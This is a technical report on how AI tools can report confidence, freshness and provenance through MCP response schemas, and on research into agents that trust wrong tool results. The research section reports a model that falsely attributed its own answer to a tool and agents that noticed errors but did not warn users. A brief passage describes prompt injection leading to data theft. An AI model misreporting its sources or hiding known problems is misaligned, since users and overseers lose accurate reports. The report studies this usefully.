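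Let x be the user's question, a the tool call, z the tool's output and y the final answer. H(y|x) is the entropy of the answer given the question, and the other terms follow the same notation. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy assume that the call affects the answer only through the tool's output, which gives:

$$H(y|x) = [H(a|x) - H(a|x,y)] + [H(z|a) - H(z|y,a)] + H(y|z,x)$$

The first bracket starts with the uncertainty in the tool call and the second with the uncertainty in the tool's output. Each then subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the final answer is known. The last term is the uncertainty in the model's answer once it has the output. The two subtracted terms are very hard to calculate because they involve all possible token sequences. The paper avoids them with what it calls the strong tool approximation. If the answer depends almost entirely on the tool's output, then anyone who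 has the answer can work out the output, so H(z|y,a) is close to zero. If the question already contains everything needed for the call, the answer adds nothing about the call, and H(a|x) and H(a|x,y) cancel out. What remains is a simple sum:

$$H(y|x) \approx H(y|z,x) + H(z|a)$$

The seal kit fits these conditions well, since the kit follows from the pump model and the photo is in the question.

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy tested the sum with three small models. For questions about iris flowers and diabetes patients, a classifier supplied the key fact. For yes/no questions, the models used a document search, and the researchers turned its similarity scores into probabilities over the top five documents. These probabilities compare the five documents only with each other, so the only possible sign that all five are irrelevant is that the probabilities are nearly equal. The table gives the AUROC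 for predicting a correct answer, averaged over the three models. The entropy of the answer here treats answers with the same meaning as one answer, even if they are worded differently.

| Task | Answer entropy alone | Tool entropy alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Document search | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Most of the improvement comes from the tool's entropy, which is a good argument for including it in the response. But the classifier in these tests was a lookup table built to report its uncertainty accurately. For half of the questions it picked a class at random and gave all classes equal probability, and for the other half it gave the correct class a high probability. If it had given its random picks a probability of 0.95, their entropy would have been low and the sum would have classed them as safe. The method assumes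 that the tool's uncertainty is known, so it can't correct for a miscalibrated tool.

### Signals that reverse in agents

Most research on agents measures the agent's own uncertainty. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) found that most methods use uncertainty to decide whether to call a tool and don't account for uncertainty or error in the tool's output. This research still matters for tool responses because a tool may be an agent whose developer wants to fill in a confidence field.

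Bouchard and Chauhan ran five models on 478 multi-step tasks, such as changing a flight or fixing a phone plan, and tested how well various measures predicted success. Some measures were based on the probabilities of the words in the agent's actions, some on a comparison with three repeated runs, and some on the model's assessment of its own run. Of the 240 results for word probabilities, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning successful runs tended to get lower scores than failed ones. In 21 of these, the whole confidence interval was below 0.5, so chance probably doesn't explain most of those 21.

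Small design choices could reverse the signal. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging the probabilities over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.725, but using only the first turn gave 0.228. The signal could also reverse between domains. For gpt-4o-mini, a score based on the least certain turn had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks, though the telecom figure is based on only a dozen successful runs. A developer who tuned a threshold on retail tasks and reused it for telecom would probably have approved the worse runs.

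Self-assessment and repeated runs did better on average but weren't reliable either. When asked whether the run had succeeded, models scored 0.75 to 0.85 on one dataset and 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks. Comparing the actions in repeated runs gave the best average, 0.705, but that figure uses the best measure for each model and dataset. This method also requires running the task three more times, which is a problem if the task has real effects, such as shipping a pump. Bouchard and Chauhan caution that using such signals as a safety gate without testing them on the specific model and domain could create "false assurance".

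Zhao and colleagues attribute some reversals to the high probability a model gives to ordinary, fluent text. If the correct call needs an unusual value and the agent fills in the default, the wrong call gets a higher probability than the correct one would have. A developer can fix this by reversing the score, but needs labelled results from the same kind of task to show that it should be reversed.

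In experiments with four models on long tasks of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that the agent's stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared late in the run. They also prove that multiplying calibrated single-step confidences doesn't necessarily give a calibrated confidence for the whole run.

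### Whether the agent's reliance follows the number

Even a well-calibrated number helps only if the agent uses it. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) asked agents to assign scientific papers to subject areas with the help of a classifier that returned a label and a confidence value. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the classifier 97.6–99.2% of the time. Agreement was 97.6% even on a group of papers where the classifier was right only 30% of the time. The agent could also have requested an anomaly score that flags likely mistakes, but in 83% of cases it made only one call and didn't request the score. The prompt told the agent to consult its tools, the models were small, and the study didn't test whether the classifier's confidence was calibrated. The confidence may also not have been very informative, since a rule that combined it with three other signals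 could recover at most about a third of the gain from a perfect choice between the available answers.

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, supplied exact probabilities, so calibration was not in question. Seven newer models had to decide in simulated tasks whether to rely on a partner, check its work or pay for a safeguard. Most decisions were already optimal without the probabilities. With them, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones, a net gain of one correct decision each.

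The same study shows that a model can react to evidence in the right direction and still choose badly. In one scenario, the cheapest option was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 bought the performance contract after the success and an even more expensive guarantee after the failure, so they overpaid both times. Language models can choose well, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice in 99% of decisions across the main benchmark.

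Zhao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the value itself can matter. They attached a score to each tool result, estimating whether the agent's call had been correct, and let the agent decide what to do next. On 193 tasks with shell commands, success rose from 39.9% to 51.8%. Replacing the score with a random number produced a statistically insignificant gain of 4 percentage points, and announcing an audit without giving a number had no effect. But on 417 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, success rose from 59.5% to 73.1% with the real score and just as much with a random one. Failed steps in AppWorld mostly produced error messages that already explained the problem, while half of the wrong shell commands produced no error text. Without the random control, the AppWorld result would also have looked like evidence that agents use confidence scores.

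The form of the signal may also matter. *CalVerT* (2026) shows an agent several calibrated readings after each action, along with one that summarises two of them, so the agent doesn't have to combine those two itself. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) found that an image classifier's uncertainty improved an agent's decisions when presented in a form the agent could act on, but that agents struggled with raw scores. It recommends that the classifier return a finished, calibrated decision. The evidence covers one type of image from one institution, and the advice works only if the classifier's developer knows what a mistake costs. The pump classifier has no access to the 1 and the 9, so it can't determine whether the agent should ship.

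None of these experiments raises a tool's tested probability from, say, 0.6 to 0.95 and measures whether the agent uses the result more. There is little reason yet to assume that it does.

### Whether a false number is worse than none

In the seal kit example, the false 0.95 led the agent to ship kits at a loss. Leaving the confidence value out would have prevented this only if the agent had then asked for a second photo. Wang and Vemuri's agent accepted nearly everything, and an agent like that loses 1.0 per kit with or without the value. Even then, a false value can do damage outside the agent, because a gate set at 0.9 will let the kit through and a person reviewing the log will see no reason to check.

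A confidence value can be imprecise and still useful if somebody has tested it. Suppose the wholesaler checks 200 results for each of the three code-path labels and finds 194 correct (97%) under `EXTRACTED`, 160 (80%) under `INFERRED` and 110 (55%) under `AMBIGUOUS`. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent should act only on `EXTRACTED`, and the wholesaler can work this out even though no tool returns a decimal. Testing three labels also takes far fewer checked results than testing ten bins. These shares hold only while conditions stay the same. If the nightly export starts failing, more `EXTRACTED` counts will be out of date but the label won't change, so the wholesaler needs to date the test and repeat it. An agent may also use wrong results despite tested labels, since reliability labels only partly reduced the use of false search results in experiments by Yang and colleagues.

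The photo tool could return its test record along with the value:

```json
"confidence": {
  "claim": "the photo shows model P-200",
  "scale": "share correct in test",
  "value": 0.80,
  "method": "classifier, raw score 0.95",
  "test": { "correct": 160, "checked": 200, "date": "2026-09-30" }
}
```

If nobody has run a test, the author can still fill in the claim and the method and enter "untested" as the value instead of the raw 0.95.

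## How a response schema enforces the fields, and what the Model Context Protocol offers

The photo tool's author can honestly enter "untested" as the confidence, but can also leave the field out. The warehouse tool's author can likewise omit the date of the count. A response schema prevents these omissions by requiring both fields. It can also force a tool to return either a value with its metadata or a reason why it has none.

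### A schema with two forms

Here is a shorter version of the warehouse response, without the retrieval and expiry times:

```json
{
  "status": "answer",
  "value": 40,
  "observed_at": "2026-10-05T06:00:00Z",
  "provenance": {
    "kind": "quoted",
    "source": "stock-export/2026-10-05"
  }
}
```

If the tool has no count to give, it returns the other form:

```json
{
  "status": "no_answer",
  "reason": "timed_out",
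  "detail": "No reply from the live count in 5 seconds. Retry after 60 seconds."
}
```

The schema describes both forms and accepts nothing else:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "oneOf": [
    {
      "properties": {
        "status": { "const": "answer" },
        "value": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0 },
        "observed_at": {
          "type": ["string", "null"],
          "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}T[0-9:]{8}Z$"
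        },
        "provenance": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "kind": { "enum": ["quoted", "computed", "inferred"] },
            "source": { "type": "string", "minLength": 1 }
          },
          "required": ["kind", "source"]
        }
      },
      "required": ["status", "value", "observed_at", "provenance"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    },
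    {
      "properties": {
        "status": { "const": "no_answer" },
        "reason": {
          "enum": ["found_nothing", "not_searched", "access_denied",
                   "timed_out", "ambiguous_query", "outside_coverage"]
        },
        "detail": { "type": "string", "minLength": 1 }
      },
      "required": ["status", "reason", "detail"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  ]
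}
```

`oneOf` means that a response must match exactly one of the two descriptions. `const` fixes a value, `enum` lists the permitted values, and `additionalProperties: false` forbids any field that the description doesn't list. A validator, the program that compares a response with the schema, would treat these responses as follows:

| Response | Outcome |
|---|---|
| `40` | Rejected, because it isn't an object |
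| `[]` | Rejected, for the same reason |
| `{"status": "answer", "value": 40}` | Rejected, because the time and provenance are missing |
| The full answer plus `"reason": "timed_out"` | Rejected, because it mixes the two forms |
| The full answer with `"observed_at": null` | Accepted |
| The full answer with the time of the query, 08:00 on Tuesday | Accepted, although the time is false |

In this schema, `null` means "unknown". The author still has to write it, so a reader can tell an unknown date from a forgotten one. The schema uses `pattern` to check the date because validators don't enforce JSON Schema's own date keyword, `format`, by default. With `format` alone, "last Monday" would pass.

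This schema has no confidence field because the tool copied the count from a file. For a tool that also returns estimates, the designer can add the field and use the keywords `if` and `then` to require it only when `kind` is `inferred`.

Two exclusive forms can't represent a partial answer. If the wholesaler has two warehouses and only one answers before the timeout, the tool has both a count and a reason for the missing data, but it must drop one to fit the schema. A designer who expects such cases should add a third form for partial answers.

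MCP has allowed schemas like this only since its newest revision, dated 28 July 2026. Earlier revisions limited an output schema to an object with a list of properties and a list of required ones. The new revision permits any keyword of the current JSON Schema version, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The proposal behind the change, which Model Context Protocol keeps as a historical record, warns that older clients may not handle the newly permitted schemas. It also gives a good reason to keep `"type": "object"` at the top of the schema, because schemas without that line once broke all the tools on a server in FastMCP, a popular Python library for MCP.

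### Who runs the check, and what happens when it fails

A schema has no effect until a program checks a response against it. The server can do this before sending the response, and the client can do it on receiving it.

MCP's official Python SDK (software development kit), a library for building servers, checks responses against the schema on the server. Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output* explains that the SDK derives this schema from the function's declared return type. In one example, a weather tool's schema requires temperature, humidity and conditions, but the service behind the tool stops sending humidity. The SDK withholds the whole response, and the model receives only the error "Error executing tool get_weather". The name of the missing field goes into the server's log. Similarly, if the warehouse export lost its date column, the agent would get a failed lookup, and an engineer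 would find `observed_at` in the log.

But the check is only as strict as the declared type. If the programmer declares that the stock function returns a whole number, the SDK produces a schema with a single required field, `result`, and `{"result": 40}` passes. So the easiest way to write the warehouse tool produces output that passes the check but contains no trust metadata.

The specification recommends that clients validate too, but doesn't require it. (The proposal behind the July change contains a "MUST" for validating outputs, but its page refers readers to the specification for binding rules.) In *mcp-response-types-lab*, cchadha2 tested clients with a server built to break its own schemas. One tool returned the price "twenty-five dollars" where the schema required a number, and left out the required product name. Another returned no structured data at all. The client in the official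 TypeScript SDK rejected both responses with an error. On 11 August 2026, Claude Desktop, claude.ai and Claude Code all let both through without an error. This was one developer's test of one server, and the apps may have changed since, but it shows that a declared schema doesn't protect the model from a faulty server.

When a client does reject a response because the date is missing, it discards the 40 too. For a delivery promise, rejection is probably better, since the model in Sethi and colleagues' tests never invented a value after an explicit error. For a rough stock report, an undated 40 may be better than nothing, which is another reason to permit `null`.

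### Whether the fields reach the model

An MCP tool response can contain the same result twice. The `content` part holds text, images and similar items, while `structuredContent` holds the data that the schema describes. The schema check covers only `structuredContent`.

According to the Python SDK's documentation, `content` is for the model and is "the only part of the result it sees", while `structuredContent` is for the application around the model. In practice, what the model sees depends on the client. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey from June 2026, examined the source code of 19 open-source clients. Ten give the model only `content`. Four give it only `structuredContent` when both are present, four forward both, and one forwards both but substitutes `structuredContent` if `content` is empty.

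If the warehouse tool returns "40 units" as text and the full dated answer as structured data, the response passes validation. But in ten of the 19 clients, the model receives only "40 units", without the required date.

The specification recommends that the server also return the structured data as JSON text in `content`. This is close to essential for trust metadata, because it gets the date to the model in every client surveyed. The two copies can still differ, and a check against the schema won't catch that. One of cchadha2's tools returned a price of $25 in the text and $9.99 in the structured data. Claude Desktop and claude.ai gave the model the $25 price, and Claude Code gave it the $9.99 price.

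Results conflict even for a single app. Jim_Beno, in *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped* (2026), put a different random marker in each part and asked models to repeat every marker they received. On 1 August, this test showed that Claude's desktop app preferred structured data. Ten days later, cchadha2 found that it preferred text. cchadha2 reached the app through a remote connector, which may explain the difference, but a tool author can't safely rely on either result.

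Jim_Beno's main finding is that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, gave the model an empty result when a tool returned only structured data. The editor still displayed the data, so anyone who looked at the screen would conclude that the model had it too. A reply on Cursor's forum confirmed the fault and advised authors to return the data as text as well.

Cursor also leaves the output schema out of the tool description it gives the model. The model therefore never sees the schema's field descriptions, such as "when the warehouse last read the ledger", and each field's name has to make sense by itself. `observed_at` is reasonably clear, but `ts` would not be. According to Jim_Beno, MCP's core maintainers in May 2026 deferred a proposal to clarify what the model should see.

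### MCP's other places for metadata

A server can attach metadata in several other places, but the protocol makes fewer demands on them:

| Place | Does anyone have to check it? | Does the model see it? |
|---|---|---|
| `structuredContent` | The server must conform to a declared schema, and the client should validate | Depends on the client |
| `isError`, a flag on the response | No | The client should pass tool execution errors to the model |
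| Content annotations: `audience`, `priority`, `lastModified` | No | No rule, and clients that extract only the text drop them |
| `_meta`, an open space for extra keys | No | Not by design, but some clients forward the whole response |
| Tool annotations, such as `readOnlyHint` | No, and the client must distrust them unless it trusts the server | No rule |

The `isError` flag marks failures such as a service that doesn't respond or a date in the wrong format. The Model Context Protocol separates these from protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool, which clients can choose whether to pass to the model. The flag suits "timed out" and "not searched", but not "found nothing", because that search worked. The flag has only two values, so the server has to put the reason in the text or structured data, which it can return in the same response.

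The Model Context Protocol's content annotations are less suited to trust metadata than they appear. `priority` runs from 0 to 1, like a probability, but the protocol defines it as importance, with 1 for data that is effectively required. If a tool author stored a confidence of 0.95 there, it would mark the guess as nearly indispensable. `audience` records whether an item is for the user or the assistant. `lastModified` comes closest to an observation time, but it records when a resource changed, not when its contents were last checked. If a clerk counts the pumps today and again finds 40, the file may still carry Monday's date. Conversely, a file copied at noon can carry today's date even if nobody has rechecked the count.

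The July revision does have a required freshness field, `ttlMs`, which sets how long, in milliseconds, a client may reuse a result. It applies to the list of available tools and to resources, which are documents that a client reads without calling a tool, but not to tool responses. Under the protocol's rules, the wholesaler's agent therefore gets an expiry time for the list that contains the stock tool, but not for the stock data the tool returns.

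`_meta` can hold anything, including a key such as `com.example/observed_at`. The Python SDK's documentation presents it as data that the application can see and the model can't, which suits metadata meant only for a gate. But Google's adk-python, one of the clients in the June survey, and opencode both pass the entire response to the model, so `_meta` isn't a safe place for anything the model must not see. `_meta` also carries the server's name and version, and the specification warns clients not to base security decisions on them because the server supplies them and nobody verifies them.

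Tool annotations are part of the tool's description, so they are the same for every call and can't give the age of a particular result. They indicate to the client whether a tool only reads data (`readOnlyHint`), might destroy something (`destructiveHint`), can safely run twice (`idempotentHint`) or interacts with external systems (`openWorldHint`). gyorgy writes in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer* that the model sees them too, but doesn't name a client that shows them to it. If a server gives no annotations, the client should assume that the tool can change things, may be destructive, can't safely run twice and interacts with external systems. This cautious default is worth copying for freshness. If the freshness field is missing, the host could treat the data as too old to act on.

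### Hint or contract

Justin Spahr-Summers raised a question about flags that a client has no reason to trust, and the argument it started also applies to trust metadata. Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a display name.

The rule that clients distrust annotations by default was a compromise. According to Model Context Protocol, the specification also calls all annotations hints and lets each client decide how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server. In practice, most clients treat any server a user has installed as trusted. The compromise therefore mostly left Spahr-Summers's question to client developers, few of whom have answered it.

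In March 2026, the maintainers proposed judging new annotations by whether they are hints or contracts. A hint informs a decision and stays useful even if some servers get it wrong. An annotation that is valuable only when it is true would have to be a contract, and something else must enforce it, such as access rights or the program that runs the tool. For example, a host that must prevent a tool from deleting files should remove the tool's write access instead of relying on `readOnlyHint`.

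The date on a stock count doesn't fit neatly into either category. If the agent uses it to decide whether to mention that the figure is from Monday, the date is a hint, and an occasional error does limited harm. If a gate uses it to approve delivery promises, the date has to be true. A sandbox can't enforce its accuracy, because the host controls which files a tool may write to but not when a warehouse job reads its ledger. Only someone with access to the export's log can check the date. The wholesaler runs its own warehouse server and can check every week, which makes the date something like a contract. A date from a supplier's server remains a hint unless the supplier agrees to similar checks.

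How much trust a field needs also depends on its value. The maintainers note that `readOnlyHint: true` from an untrusted server is useless, because a client would use it to skip a confirmation. `destructiveHint: true` from the same server only adds a confirmation, so believing it does little harm. Similarly, a host risks little by believing an unknown server that dates its own count to last month, but should be slower to believe one that dates every count to this minute. If the old date is wrong, the host may check the count unnecessarily, but a false recent date can lead it to promise pumps that don't exist.

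### A proposal for marks on results

SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", is a formal proposal to change MCP by adding marks to the data that passes through a tool. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI proposed it in response to gaps that both companies found when running MCP in production. It addresses the risk of data theft. An agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send messages out may follow instructions hidden in a web page and send the private data to an attacker.

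The proposed marks on results include `sensitiveHint` (low, medium or high), `privateHint`, `openWorldHint` for content from outside, `maliciousActivityHint` for signs of an attack, and `attribution`, which records where the data came from. Requests can carry marks too, so the next tool gets the context.

Model Context Protocol (2026) summarises three rules for combining marks over a session. Sensitivity can rise but never fall. A true-or-false mark stays true once any result sets it to true. Attribution keeps every source added during the session. Suppose the wholesaler's agent reads a stock count with low sensitivity, then a customer's credit record with high sensitivity and a private mark, then a public web page. The session is now highly sensitive, private and exposed to outside content, and its attribution lists all three sources. A host could then refuse to let the agent send email,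 even if the next result is another harmless stock count. Because the rules are cautious, a long session will probably end up with most of the marks set.

These marks would help little with the 40 pumps, because none of them gives the data's age, the probability that it is correct or a reason for a missing answer. "Trust" in SEP-1913 concerns whether data is confidential or hostile. Only `attribution` overlaps with the warehouse schema, and it covers part of provenance. gyorgy adds that the server still declares the marks itself, so a server that falsely describes its tools can also falsely mark its results.

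The proposal isn't in the protocol's July revision or in Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, an index of accepted and final proposals. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, the founding document of the group that discusses such proposals, listed it as a draft in April 2026, which means it has a sponsor and is under informal review. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, kapil8811 submitted a first Python library for declaring the marks. The charter also leaves open whether tool responses should have annotations of this kind at all. Until the maintainers decide, a tool author who wants the date of a count in every response has to put it in the tool's own output schema.

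### What the fields cost

Without spaces, the warehouse answer is 133 characters long, while `{"value":40}` is 12. The extra 121 characters hardly matter for one pump, but full metadata on every row would make a list of 200 products about 24,000 characters longer. A client that forwards both `content` and `structuredContent` doubles that. All 200 counts come from the same export, so the tool can avoid much of this extra length by giving the date and source once at the top and repeating them only for rows that differ.

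Tool authors also have to do more work, and few have done it so far. A companion to the survey of clients, also titled *Structured Content vs Content*, examined the source code of 22 popular MCP servers and found that only three return structured data. It chose servers that show different approaches, so the share isn't a reliable estimate for all servers. The search service Tavily supplies relevance scores with its results, but its MCP server discards them when it turns the results into text. Supabase's database tools declare output schemas, but a library between the tools and the client strips them out, and according to the documentation, clients should extract the data from the text. Firecrawl's server uses a library that gives authors no way to return structured data. Plain text is sometimes the right choice, as with Context7, a server that delivers documentation for a model to read.

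The most harmful effect is that authors enter values just to pass validation, like the false Tuesday timestamp. Strict checking makes this more tempting, because one missing field can make the client lose the whole response, as the missing humidity value did in the Python SDK's weather example. Authors can fill the provenance field the same way, since `minLength` rejects an empty source but accepts "n/a".

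Permitting `null` removes the excuse for inventing a date, and it also records which dates are missing. If 30% of the counts in a month of logs have no date, the wholesaler can find out which products they belong to and fix the export. If those rows had been filled in with the current time instead, the logs would look complete.

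## What agents do when a tool result is wrong or labelled unreliable

The model can receive the date of the warehouse count and still ignore it. Logs rarely show how often that happens, because they seldom contain the right answer. Yang and colleagues deliberately made tools return false answers. Since they had both the true and the false answer for every task, they could count how often agents repeated the false one and test whether labels, instructions or training made the agents more careful.

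### How the researchers made the tools wrong

The study covers three tools and 14 models from six families. The first tool was web search. Agents used their own queries to answer 418 factual questions, and another model rewrote the search results before the agents received them. For a question about the German chancellor, the rewritten pages named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. Cruder versions gave "11", the answer to a different question, or an invented person called Teslan Fengrave.

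The second tool was a sub-agent, a model that reads a document for the main agent and summarizes it in five sentences. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. For example, the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, described the Transformer as using convolution instead of attention.

The third tool was a code executor, which ran programs that the agent wrote to solve arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. With a factor of 1.1, a true result of 200 could become 220, 181.8, −220 or −181.8.

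The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer repeats the false content, out of all runs in which the agent received it. The override rate is the same share on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool, in at least two of three attempts. The table gives the averages over all 14 models for the plausible errors:

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
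| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

### How far these numbers show overreliance

A high adoption rate isn't necessarily the agent's fault. Developers add a search tool because models lack information, and these models answered only 54.7% of the search questions correctly from memory. The search test was also harsh. It changed every result that addressed the question, so a second search returned the same false value. A careful person who found several pages that agreed would probably believe them too.

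The override rate is better evidence because it measures how often models abandoned a right answer they could produce. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results. The override rate was 53.9% for facts that never change, almost the same as the 56.1% for fast-changing facts, where deferring to a search would make sense because a model's memory may be out of date.

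Adoption of wrong tool results rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for fast-changing ones. A stock count changes faster than most of these facts and isn't in the model's memory, so the wholesaler should expect its agent to repeat most wrong counts.

Agents caught crude errors more often than plausible ones, but still adopted many of them. They adopted unrelated values such as "11" in 12.6% of search runs and invented values in 36.9%. They also adopted 24.5% of code executor results that were off by more than a factor of two. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, yet adopted the false output on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve. Resistance to errors from one tool also didn't carry over to another. Meta's Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9% of the plausible errors from the code executor but 67.7% of those from search.

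Six of the models also received the same false content from the user instead of a tool. In the arithmetic task, adoption of the wrong number was 1.8% when the user supplied it and 40.2% when it came from the code executor. Part of this gap may reflect obedience rather than greater trust in tools, because the prompt in the tool condition also instructed the agent to use the tool to solve the problem. In the search task, adoption was about the same whether the content came from the user (77.4%) or the tool (75.4%).

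On harder tasks, the override rate was 21.4% for arithmetic word problems, 47.3% for questions that need several facts, and 91.9% for questions about long documents. The last figure is weaker evidence because the agent hadn't read the document and had four options to choose from, so some of its correct answers without the tool were probably guesses. When agents had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, false results from both tools reduced accuracy from over 98% to between 20% and 26%.

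### Four stronger models

The researchers repeated the search test with four stronger models on 90 of the questions, with one run per question. Adoption was 52.0% for GPT-5.4, 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 48.9% for Grok 4.6. Override rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%. These are lower than the averages for the 14 models, but the sample is small, and Sonnet 5's override rate of 33.3% has a 95% interval from 13.6% to 54.5%. The test didn't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

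In the system card for Sonnet 5, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic reports markedly less hallucination than in Sonnet 4.6. A model that hallucinates less can evidently still repeat what a faulty tool returns.

### Noticing a problem without telling the user

Agents often seem to notice that something is wrong. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when its output was false than when it was correct. The reasoning some models write before answering gives more direct evidence. In runs where Qwen3-235B-Think adopted a false number from the code executor, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 96.0% of the time and the correct value 64.2% of the time. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-Think, the shares were 87.9% and 73.0%.

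Across search and code execution, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content warned the user about it. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in 53.3% of the search runs where it adopted false content. Without that model, the overall rate falls to 1.5%. Qwen3-30B-Think gave no warning in any of the 355 code runs just described.

These numbers probably somewhat overstate the gap between how often agents notice a conflict and how often they report it. A remark about rounding or formatting could also count as a "conflict". For the GPT and Gemini models, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning, which in most cases mentioned conflicts less often. Every prompt also required a final line with a short answer, which may have discouraged caveats, although the agents were free to write a warning above it. Still, Sethi and colleagues found a similar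 lack of warnings in a different setting, where only one of 5,111 responses to unusable tool results gave a value and warned that it might be unreliable.

Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three models just after the first output from the code executor. Among outputs that the models later accepted, the classifier separated the altered ones from the correct ones with an AUROC of at least 0.993. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about the error even when that information had no effect on the answer.

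*STALE* (2026) found a similar gap in agents' memories of their users. Across 400 scenarios in which new information made a stored memory obsolete, models didn't reliably apply the update even when they recognised that the memory was out of date.

### Correct answers with a false account of the tool

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the reverse problem. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491. The model gave 491 as its answer but reported it as the tool's result. It tended to do this when a tool result was inaccurate or surprising. The system card includes a worked example but no figure for how often this happened.

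To find out why, Anthropic traced the internal features that influenced the answer. The model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and that result outweighed the 492 from the tool. Features associated with deception became active immediately after the model wrote 491. When Anthropic had the model generate the user's next message, it wrote things like "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concludes that the wrong report began as an error, which the model then recognised as misleading.

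This run is a success under the adoption measure because the final answer is right. But the user doesn't learn that the tool is broken, and the model may not be able to correct the next error from memory. If the wholesaler's agent silently replaced a suspicious count with a more plausible one, nobody would repair the export.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of reporting. Each of its 100 tasks fixes the tool's failure before the agent writes anything, so a tester can compare every claim in the report with the evidence the agent had. Agents under a policy called an evidence contract made substantially fewer reporting errors and still gave useful responses at a high rate.

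### What a reliability label changed

Yang and colleagues' label experiment comes closest to testing the required fields this report covers. It used web search, the plausible errors and six of the 14 models. The researchers added a reliability or source field to every search result and one sentence to the system prompt. For reliability, the sentence read, "When choosing your answer, consider the stated reliability of each search result." In a second version, they kept the field but left out the sentence. With neither the field nor the sentence, the adoption rate was 75.4%.

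| Label on every result | Adoption with the instruction | Adoption without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: Low | 70.3% | 73.8% |
| Reliability: High | 74.9% | 74.6% |
| Reliability: 0.10 | 71.5% | 75.3% |
| Reliability: 0.50 | 71.8% | 74.7% |
| Reliability: 0.95 | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| Source: Reuters | 72.2% | 75.2% |
| Source: X | 71.1% | 74.9% |

With the instruction, the agent repeated the false value 5.1 percentage points less often under "Low" than in the baseline, but that comparison changes both the label and the prompt. With the instruction held constant, the rate was 4.6 points lower under "Low" than under "High". On questions where the agent received the false value under both labels, the difference was 4.4 points (95% interval 2.9 to 5.9). The label therefore had a small effect. In 100 runs, changing "High" to "Low" would stop the agent from repeating the false value about four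 or five times, but it would still repeat it about 70 times.

The numeric labels worked less well. In the matched comparison, adoption was 2.3 points higher with a label of 0.95 than with 0.10, but the difference was not significant after correction for 154 comparisons. One possible reason is that each search result already contained a relevance score, which the researchers left unchanged, so the agent had two numbers to interpret.

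The right-hand column is the most important result for tool authors. Without the instruction, "Low" and "High" were less than a point apart, and none of the labels had a significant effect on average across the six models, even though the models received the reliability field.

The instruction could also reduce adoption of the false value when the label gave no reason for doubt. GPT-OSS-20B adopted the false value in 81.4% of runs at baseline and 83.0% with a Reuters label alone. Adding the instruction to consider the source lowered this to 68.5%, so most of the reduction for this model came from the instruction.

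A tool's author usually doesn't control the host's system prompt. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool returns an error or an unusable result. Adding a reliability field will therefore probably have little effect if the author relies on such a framework to tell the model how to respond to it.

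The experiment also didn't test labels where they should help most, which is when an agent can choose a "High" result over a "Low" one. Every result in a run had the same label, so the agent could only answer from memory or admit that it didn't know. The researchers labelled only false results, so the experiment can't show how often "Low" would make an agent discard a correct one. They also didn't include the four stronger models.

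### Instructions without any label

The researchers also gave the same six models three other instructions, without labels. The first was to compare the central claim with the model's prior knowledge and the task's constraints. The second was to run a different follow-up search if a result conflicted with that knowledge. The third was to report conflicting evidence to the user. The matched change in the table counts only questions on which the agent received the false value both with and without the intervention, so it is a fairer measure than the difference between the raw rates.

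| Condition | Adoption of false results | Matched change | Accuracy with correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label or instruction | 75.4% | – | 94.2% |
| "Low" label and instruction to consider it | 70.3% | −4.0 points | Not measured |
| Compare with prior knowledge | 67.6% | −5.3 points | 90.9% |
| Verify with another search | 70.0% | −4.0 points | 94.2% |
| Disclose conflicts | 72.0% | −2.9 points | 93.3% |

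An instruction to verify, which needs no metadata, reduced adoption as much as a "Low" label with its own instruction. The instruction to verify may work better in practice, because the follow-up search in this experiment always returned the same false value. It also reduced adoption from 39.0% to 35.2% with the sub-agent and from 40.2% to 30.4% with the code executor.

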